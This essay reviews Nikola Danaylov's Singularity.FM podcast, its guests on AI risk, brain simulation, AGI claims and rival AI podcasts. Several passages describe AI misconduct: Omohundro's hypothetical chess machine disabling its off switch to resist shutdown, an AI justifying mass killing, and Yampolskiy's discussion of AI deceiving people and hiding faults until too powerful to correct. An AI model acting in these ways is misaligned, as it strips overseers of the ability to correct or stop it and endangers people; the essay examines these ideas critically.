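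Of these guests, Stuart Russell showed most clearly that people within the field also worried about AI. He is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,300 universities use. In *Stuart Russell on Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 13 September 2018, he discussed what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Similarly, a machine that pursues exactly the goal people gave it could be disastrous if they left something out.

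Russell's "3 Laws" are his proposed solution. The machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. The uncertainty gives it a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of gaining people 10 points and a 20% chance of losing them 20. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 4 points, while letting a person stop the plan if it is bad raises that to 8.

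This directly answers Omohundro's example of the chess machine, which disabled its switch because it was certain about its goal. But it relies on the person's ability to recognise a bad plan, which gets harder as plans get more complicated. The benefit also shrinks as the machine becomes surer of what people want, whether or not it is right.

Russell also has hopes for AI, and told Danaylov that he dreams of a Golden Age. In his slides for a 2020 talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he estimates that a trip to Australia in 1800 took ten years, cost a billion dollars and would probably have killed the traveller, while today it takes a day and costs $1,000. If AI made houses, schools and surgery cheaper to the same degree, everyone on Earth could live decently. He also quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, saying that people should expect machines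 to take control at some stage.

These interviews fit Danaylov's own impression of how the field changed. He told Philosophy Portal that when he raised ethics at technical conferences in 2011 and 2012, nobody wanted to hear about it and he quickly became unpopular. He thinks people have become more aware of the subject in the past ten years. This is one man's recollection, but it agrees with how the *Scientific American* review of Barrat's book described AI researchers at the time.

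### The case that nobody can simulate a brain

On 31 May 2015 Danaylov posted *The Singularity Isn't Near and the Brain Can't Be Simulated*, an interview with the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. In their book *The Relativistic Brain*, Nicolelis and Cicurel argue that no Turing machine, and therefore no digital computer, can simulate a human brain. If they are right, nobody will ever build an em, Robin Hanson's word for a computer emulation of a particular human brain.

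A blog post, *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), summarises the reasoning. Nerve cells fire in roughly digital spikes, but together they also produce electromagnetic fields, with the bundles of fibres in the brain's white matter acting as coils. These fields vary continuously and affect the cells in turn. The brain is therefore more like an analogue computer, in which the information is part of the hardware and nobody can copy it out as software. Nicolelis and Cicurel add that computers handle only the form of information, whereas brains also handle a "Gödelian" kind that carries meaning.

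Nicolelis and Cicurel offered 23 predictions so that other scientists could test the theory. According to one, the coils stop working during deep sleep and anaesthesia. They deserve credit for making predictions, but this one wouldn't settle the argument. Even if the coils behaved exactly as predicted, a computer might still be able to simulate them, just as engineers simulate the electromagnetic fields in motors and aerials. Nicolelis and Cicurel would have to show that thought depends on details too fine for any approximation to capture. In the abstract published by Nicolelis Lab, they claim to "refute the possibility" of a simulation, which is much too strong.

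Nicolelis also told Kathleen Miles, now executive editor of Noema Magazine, that the brain is like the weather or the stock market, whose behaviour diverges from anyone's equations. But forecasters simulate the weather every day, and their simulations still produce realistic storms after drifting away from the real weather within a week or two. A simulated brain might likewise be able to think even if it failed to predict what the original brain would do.

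This opinion wasn't new in 2015. Nicolelis had called the singularity "a bunch of hot air" two years earlier, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013). It matters less to AI risk than to mind uploading, because an AI doesn't have to copy a brain to be dangerous. His predictions about AI itself have aged badly. He told Miles that text composed by a computer would have no metaphors, second meanings or irony, but chatbots now produce all three on request.

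### How Danaylov's own views changed

The archive documents Danaylov's own opinions better than anyone else's. He told Philosophy Portal that he had been "a total singularity fan" for four or five years, until Schroeder gave him the advice about lenses. By the time Kupper and Perry interviewed him in 2015, he was less convinced that the singularity would happen at all. They don't say in their summary which guests had raised his doubts.

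That November Danaylov published a talk attacking Singularity University, where he had studied. He summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". He said the school withheld hundreds of lecture videos from the public in case people stopped paying for courses, while Harvard and MIT released many of theirs for free. The school had set out to improve a billion lives in ten years and, by his estimate, was far behind schedule. Its president, Rob Nail, called him within two days and said that some of his points were good and some were bad, but did not specify which.

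One of Danaylov's complaints in the talk was that the school paid too little attention to the singularity, though the talk is easy to mistake for an attack on the singularity itself. He asked what could be more important, and compared the school to chocolate fudge that isn't about the chocolate. Even his 2017 book was fairly hopeful. According to Mind Matters' *Peering Into the Future with Nikola Danaylov*, the book offers immortality, utopia and freedom from biological limits as reasons not to fear the singularity.

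His essay "The AI Story", published in August 2021 as Chapter 11 of an online book, is much darker. He argues that an AI's origins will determine how it treats people. An AI from a military laboratory will sort them into allies and enemies, and one from a company into customers and products. An open-source AI might see them as parents or friends, but he thinks the first two are more likely because of who is paying for the research. He also writes that an AI might come to see itself as the pinnacle of evolution and use that to justify killing billions of people, much as humans justify killing 73 billion animals a year.

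Danaylov concludes that people and AIs both need stories with no single hero and no hierarchy, because "a multiplicity is ethically better than a singularity" and also safer. He told Philosophy Portal in 2026 that it is safer because a single species can go extinct all at once, whereas life with many species carries on.

This is a good argument for diversity if the aim is for something to survive, but it is less reassuring for humans, who could be one of the species that dies out. Many powerful AIs might keep one another in check, but they might also compete for the resources people need. Omohundro's chess machine would resist its owner even if it had no story about its place in evolution. Stories could still matter for today's chatbots, which learn from human writing, including writing about AI.

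### Did he expect too much of AI?

That September, Caitlin Cory criticised the essay in *Danaylov: Right on Technology, Wrong on AI*, published by Mind Matters. She liked his view of technology as a tool but thought he greatly overestimated what AI would become. She cited sceptics including the computer scientists Michael I. Jordan and Erik J. Larson and the Google engineer François Chollet. Jordan had said that AI was good at low-level pattern recognition but only imitated human intelligence at the cognitive level. Cory added that AI is narrow and limited to algorithms, and that it lacks creativity, understanding and subjective experience. She thought totalitarian governments were a more likely danger than AI overlords, citing China's use of facial recognition.

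Cory works for the Discovery Institute, which publishes Mind Matters and is best known for promoting intelligent design, the idea that a designer shaped living things. On the site, the institute asks for donations to support work in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". An organisation with that belief has a reason to hope that AI will fall short of human abilities. But Jordan and Chollet don't work for it, and Cory's arguments deserve an answer regardless of her employer.

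Danaylov said most experts believed AI would probably equal human intelligence in time, so a list of what it couldn't do in 2021 is weak evidence against that prediction. Subjective experience is irrelevant, since a machine could outperform people or harm them without feeling anything. Cory was right about the danger from governments, but it doesn't make the danger from AI itself less likely.

Her description of AI as narrow is now out of date. In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (2026), a programmer with nearly two decades at one employer reports no longer personally writing any code at work, something "unimaginable to me only a year ago". This is one person in one trade, but programming requires far more than low-level pattern recognition, and the same AI models also translate, write essays and do advanced mathematics. Rushkoff's doubts from 2024 look weaker for the same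 reason.

Danaylov opened "The AI Story" with a much bolder forecast, which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made in 1993. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, and people are still in charge in late 2026. The first half of the forecast has held up better, and Vinge was certainly closer than Chomsky was in 2013. No AI in 2023 was superhuman in every area, but Vinge was predicting the means to create such an AI, and engineers have built today's far more capable systems largely by extending methods they already had then.

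### Kurzweil, Marx and the move to Claude

By 2026 Danaylov was more concerned with who controls AI. In *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude*, written on 3 March under the name Socrates (2026), he said he had switched because of the companies' values, not their technology. On 27 February Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Danaylov also objected to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president and his wife, to the company's plans for advertisements, and to "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. He urged readers to cancel too, because he thought OpenAI was losing enough money to be vulnerable to a boycott.

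He treats OpenAI's deal as the one Anthropic had turned down, but doesn't discuss its terms. He also reports OpenAI's estimate that about half a million weekly users show signs of mania or psychosis without comparing it with the rate in the general population, so it is hard to tell how many of these cases are related to ChatGPT. Even so, his main concern is clearly closer to Cory's warning about governments than to Muehlhauser's warning about superhuman AI, and he still wants AI to flourish.

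In *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* (August 2026), Danaylov compares Kurzweil's forecast to Karl Marx's belief that history led inevitably to communism. He accepts that the price of computing has fallen for decades, as Kurzweil's graphs show, but objects to the last of Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution, in which the universe "wakes up". He calls the whole scheme "creationism in scientific clothing" because it puts humanity at the centre of a cosmic plan and promises immortality and abundance.

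Danaylov argues that believing in an inevitable future does harm even if the prediction comes true, because the people building the technology can then say that nobody could have stopped it. He grew up in communist Bulgaria, where textbooks described an inevitable future, but he doesn't argue that Kurzweil must be wrong because Marx was. He also admits that he once profited from quoting Kurzweil and now profits from doubting him, and tells readers to discount his opinion accordingly.

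He is right that a trend in computer prices doesn't give the universe a purpose. His biological argument is weaker. Following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, he says that evolution branches like a bush and has no goal, so there is no reason to expect it to lead to machine intelligence. He may have taken some of this from Nicolelis, who had used Gould's work to argue against brain simulation on the show in 2015. But AI companies, unlike evolution, are deliberately trying to produce more intelligent machines, and they could succeed whether or not evolution was heading that way.

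The essay ends with what Danaylov calls a "falsifiable wager". He says that AI has to borrow its sense of what matters from people, and that a machine will stop being a tool when it decides this for itself, "without borrowing an ounce from living beings". The bet seems hard to settle. Every large language model learns from human writing, so Danaylov could always say that it had borrowed something from people. People would also fail this test, since they get most of their ideas about what matters from other people.

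## Criticism of the interviewing and range, and comparison with later AI podcasts

The best-documented criticism of Danaylov as an interviewer comes from one of his guests, the economist Robin Hanson. They argued throughout their second interview, in February 2013, and continued on their blogs.

### The argument with Robin Hanson

Hanson was writing a book about a future economy of ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. An em would be software, so people could copy it, save it or run it faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through a year in under nine hours. He used economics to forecast how ems would work, vote and punish crimes.

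Danaylov had read a draft, and some of the details appalled him. In *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, Danaylov (2013) objected to collective punishment, private courts and police, and fast ems having 1,000 times as many votes as slow ones. Ems that could not pay their storage fees would be deleted or restored from an old back-up, which he compared to shooting people who fail to pay their rent. He argued that no social science could justify such things because they are ethical and political questions. He concluded that Hanson's libertarian bias had produced "extremist politics in disguise".

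He liked Hanson personally, and asked readers to watch both interviews and judge for themselves. But he was shocked to hear Hanson say that the Third Reich "will be a democracy by now", presumably meaning if it had survived. He acknowledged that Hanson said this during a heated argument.

In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson replied that Danaylov was objecting to any prediction of what societies will do. As Hanson read him, Danaylov thought that nobody can forecast people's choices better than chance, because people have free will and care about ethics. Hanson had not watched any of the roughly 90 other interviews, but he was sure that Danaylov had let many forecasts pass without objection. He guessed that Danaylov accepted idealistic predictions and resisted cynical ones, such as a future with more inequality.

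Danaylov and Hanson were partly arguing about different things. Hanson could predict, without recommending it, that companies will delete ems who don't pay. Danaylov calls these predictions "suggestions" but quotes no passage in which Hanson recommends what he predicts, so his charge of extremism is unproven.

Hanson's reply is also unfair. Danaylov never said that social prediction was impossible. In the same post, he quotes Hanson's claim, from a draft, that people would know much more about the future if they tried harder, and he fully agrees with it. Hanson leaves that out. Hanson's guess about idealistic predictions is more plausible, since Danaylov was an enthusiast for the singularity in the show's early years, but Hanson gives no example. Danaylov has since attacked Kurzweil's very idealistic promises of immortality and abundance.

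Danaylov had a good point, though he put it badly. A forecast can depend on political assumptions that the forecaster doesn't notice. Suppose each em has one vote. A rich em could make 999 copies of itself before an election and control 1,000 votes. If the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, an em at 1,000 times normal speed costs as much to run as 1,000 ems at normal speed. Giving the fast em 1,000 votes would therefore remove this reason to make copies. An economist can explain why ems might adopt this rule, but economics alone doesn't determine whether they would choose it over banning copying before elections, or giving one vote to each original human and none to the copies.

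The Singularity Weblog archive shows that Hanson came back for a third interview after publishing the book as *The Age of Em* in 2016. Danaylov repeated his charge in 2026, in a text in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Robin Hanson (part 2)*. He called Hanson brilliant and gracious but said that Hanson's work contained ethical and political decisions "wearing the costume of impartial analysis". Danaylov still didn't distinguish forecasts from recommendations or answer Hanson's reply.

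### Jad Tarifi's claim to have built AGI

Danaylov can also be too easily impressed, and his interviews with Jad Tarifi are the clearest example. Tarifi spent nearly a decade at Google, where he founded a generative AI team, and now runs Integral AI, a small company in Tokyo. *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI* (Danaylov, 2024) introduces a two-hour conversation with him under the title "We Now Have All the Ingredients for AGI". A year later, Tarifi announced that his company had an "AGI-capable" model.

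In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) called Tarifi's announcement "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", or at least that its foundation may have. He wrote that he couldn't stop saying "Wow" during the interview. In the Play Podcasts feed, the episode's title began with "Breaking".

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text. Tarifi said that his model instead compresses knowledge into abstract concepts and works out the details when it needs them. It also keeps learning by making a plan, acting on it and training on the results. It then "dreams" to consolidate its memories and updates its own weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. Continual learning is hard because a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Tarifi said his model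 avoids.

He also had a plan for making AGI safe. The model would simulate possible futures and choose actions that increase people's freedom, including their ability to know, choose and act. But one person's freedom often reduces another's, so someone would have to tell the model how to weigh them. A mistake in that weighting could lead to the King Midas problem that Russell had described on the same show.

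Integral AI set three conditions for AGI in its announcement. The system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar domains without existing data or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or side effects, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. These are demanding, but they don't specify how many skills the system must learn, so a machine could meet them without being able to do most intellectual work.

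The energy condition would be easy to check. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, so someone who practises a skill for 100 hours uses about 10 kilowatt-hours. Integral AI could have published the equivalent figure for one of its robots, but the announcement contains no measurements.

Outsiders had little evidence by which to judge the claims. The Blaze's *NO HANDS* repeated them, using "allegedly" several times, and said the possible risks and side effects were unclear. HostZealot's *Japanese Startup Claims Creation of AGI* (2025) noted that the company's definition of AGI differed from the usual one. Neither outlet had tested the model, and there appears to be no independent test.

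Three months later, the company sounded less advanced in a Bloomberg story republished as The Star's *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026). Tarifi said the next step was for someone to tell a robot to make a coffee and for the robot to teach itself how. Integral AI had 15 staff, had raised about $5.5 million, and wanted another $10 million to prepare its Genesis model for release later in the year. There is no sign of a release so far.

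There is better evidence for judging claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both suggested that AGI had arrived with Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had defined the term, whereas Integral AI had. But the independent ARC Prize had tested Astra on puzzles in unfamiliar environments, and it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. People can still disagree about whether these results show AGI.

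It is unclear how hard Danaylov pressed Tarifi. His notes summarise Tarifi's answers without giving the questions, and mention no demonstration, test result or second opinion. He did hedge with the word "may", and he told Bloomberg that the company's claims were "extremely bold". He added that a company that can't afford the existing approach has to invent a new one. That explains why Tarifi would try something different, but gives no reason to think it worked.

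Danaylov had studied ethics and politics but not engineering. He challenged Hanson on ethics and politics, and seems to have been more trusting when Tarifi discussed engineering. Two guests are too few to establish a pattern, but a listener should probably rely on him less for questions about engineering.

### How much of the show is about AI risk

Listeners who come to Singularity.FM for AI risk might complain that most of the show is about something else. Readers can check this in the numbered archive on Singularity Weblog by counting the episodes in which Danaylov interviews someone and the title or his notes show that a main subject was whether advanced AI could be catastrophic or how to prevent that.

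Thirteen of the 333 entries, or 3.9%, clearly qualify. Yampolskiy has three and the writer Calum Chace has two, while Muehlhauser, de Garis, Barrat, Omohundro, Armstrong, Tallinn, Tegmark and Russell have one each. The count leaves out nine entries from around the end of 2013, but even if all nine qualified, the share would be only 6.6%.

About ten more interviews are borderline, including those with Anissimov and Sandberg and later ones with the astronomer Martin Rees, the futurist David Wood and the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of much of the thinking about existential risk. Adding these to the thirteen brings the share to about 7%. Danaylov has never promised a podcast about AI risk, but the complaint is fair if someone expects one.

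More surprisingly, none of the thirteen is later than Russell's interview in September 2018, although the archive has 106 entries after it. Danaylov was still interested in AI, and the abbreviation appears in 18 of the latest 50 titles, compared with 2 of the first 50. But the recent titles often pair it with another subject, such as Zen, emotional intelligence or storytelling.

He also recorded little while AI was becoming front-page news, and missed much of the public argument that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although he had been covering the subject for over a decade. Early that year he had interviewed seven people about stories, partly to help with a book he was struggling to write. Play Podcasts lists only four interviews in 2023, with Torres, two futurists and the storyteller Martin Shaw. He then released none for 14 months, until December 2024.

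Still, there is a good case for Danaylov's range. He says in his notes on Play Podcasts that he wanted to bring ethics into conversations about technology when few others did, and to be "a bit of a gadfly" instead of spreading the ideas of one movement. An AI researcher may know how to make a system follow instructions without knowing who should be allowed to give those instructions. On who should be allowed to, it helps to hear from guests like Jacinta González, who discussed immigration enforcement, the data company Palantir and surveillance.

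A broad show can also include guests who question what specialists take for granted. Danaylov invited the science journalist Adam Becker because he admired Becker's book attacking Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space. He also interviewed Richard Jones, a critic of transhumanism. Someone who listened only to people working on AI risk might not hear either objection at length. But Danaylov seldom stays with one problem for several episodes, so his archive is a poor place to learn the subject in order.

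Published criticism from listeners is scarce. Ratings in podcast directories are high, and the testimonials on Danaylov's own site are naturally favourable. Ryan Hodges made a friendly joke about the show's range, suggesting that Danaylov rename it The Plurality. Under Hanson's post, one reader commented in 2025 that Danaylov's opinions had since become typical of social scientists and of educated people on the left, which is a complaint about politics more than interviewing. No professional critic seems to have written a full review of the show. Danaylov has been harder on his interviewing than most of his listeners have, particularly after the Lanier and Chomsky episodes.

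### Later podcasts on AI

Most of today's best-known podcasts on AI and its risks started long after Danaylov's. Singularity.FM is older than two of the organisations behind them. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, started in 2011, and Tegmark and Tallinn's Future of Life Institute in 2014.

| Podcast | Started | Main subjects | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity.FM | 2010 | Technology, the future and ethics | No |
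| Future of Life Institute Podcast | Mid-2010s | Existential risk, especially from AI | Most episodes |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | 2017 | Major global problems, increasingly AI | Yes |
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 2018 | AI at first, now almost anything | Recent episodes |
| AXRP | 2020 | Technical research on AI risk | Yes |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2020 | AI, economics and history | Yes |

AXRP, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is the most technical of these. Its host, the AI researcher Daniel Filan, takes guests through their papers, including the assumptions behind a proof or the design of an experiment. Danaylov asks broader questions, such as how anyone can know whether an AI is safe. His show is easier for beginners to follow, but someone who wants to know whether a particular safety method works will learn much more from Filan.

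Fridman is closer to Danaylov in range, so any criticism of Danaylov's breadth would also apply to him. Unlike Danaylov, Fridman studied and worked in AI research. His first guest, in April 2018, was Tegmark, whom Danaylov interviewed about the same book two months later. But Fridman's podcast also includes an episode in which Robin Hanson talks at length about alien civilisations and how some of them might expand through space for a few billion years before they meet.

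Fridman interviewed Bostrom in 2020, and he and Dwarkesh Patel each interviewed Yudkowsky in 2023. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the two people most obviously missing from Danaylov's archive. Patel has also questioned the heads of leading AI companies at length about how they train their models and what they expect to happen next. Danaylov's episode titles show no comparable run of interviews with the people building the most capable systems.

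Danaylov is more independent than the hosts of some specialist podcasts. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on reducing AI risk. Both organisations' podcasts often go into more detail than Danaylov does, but their hosts work for employers that already consider the risk serious. Danaylov has no such employer, so he is freer to interview both people who take the risk seriously and people who dismiss it.

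None of these shows is mainly a debate. Liron Shapira challenges his guests more on Doom Debates. He interviewed Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had been Danaylov's eleventh guest. Shapira asked Goertzel for his "P(doom)", meaning his probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and whether superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Goertzel expected AGI by 2029 and compared aligning it to good parenting. They also argued about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Goertzel called the thesis "dishonest". Asking every guest for a probability makes their answers easier to compare than those in Danaylov's archive, although the number can sound more precise than the reasoning behind it.

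Fridman and Patel also have far larger audiences than Danaylov. Fridman's YouTube channel has several million subscribers and Patel's has more than a million. Audience size is a poor guide to quality, however. AXRP has a much smaller audience than Fridman's show because few people want to listen to a detailed two-hour discussion of an alignment paper.

### Yampolskiy on two shows

Yampolskiy's interviews with Danaylov in 2018 and Fridman in 2024 allow a more direct comparison, because both were long conversations about whether anyone can control advanced AI. Danaylov's interview shared its title with *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a book Yampolskiy had just edited, and covered topics from the limits of AI safety to the proposed emergency task force.

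In Fridman's interview, which lasted more than two hours, Yampolskiy distinguished the dangers in more detail. He separated the risk that AI kills everyone from the risk that it causes enormous suffering, and from "ikigai risk", in which people survive but lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. They also covered deception by AI, the limits of mathematical verification, open-source models and whether to pause development. Fridman also strayed from the subject towards the end, when they discussed aliens and whether the universe is a simulation.

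Fridman challenged Yampolskiy on several points. For example, he raised the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that engineers build AI step by step and can correct its faults as they go. Yampolskiy replied that this may work for tools but fails for an agent smarter than its makers, because they can't predict what it will do. LeCun's argument is stronger if AI improves gradually and its early failures are small enough to survive, but weaker if a system can hide its faults until it is too powerful to correct.

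Danaylov may have raised similar objections in 2018, but his notes list only the topics, so checking would mean listening to the whole recording. Fridman's interview has a transcript, which anyone can search for LeCun's name in seconds. Danaylov could remove much of this disadvantage by publishing transcripts of his old interviews, which AI can now produce cheaply.
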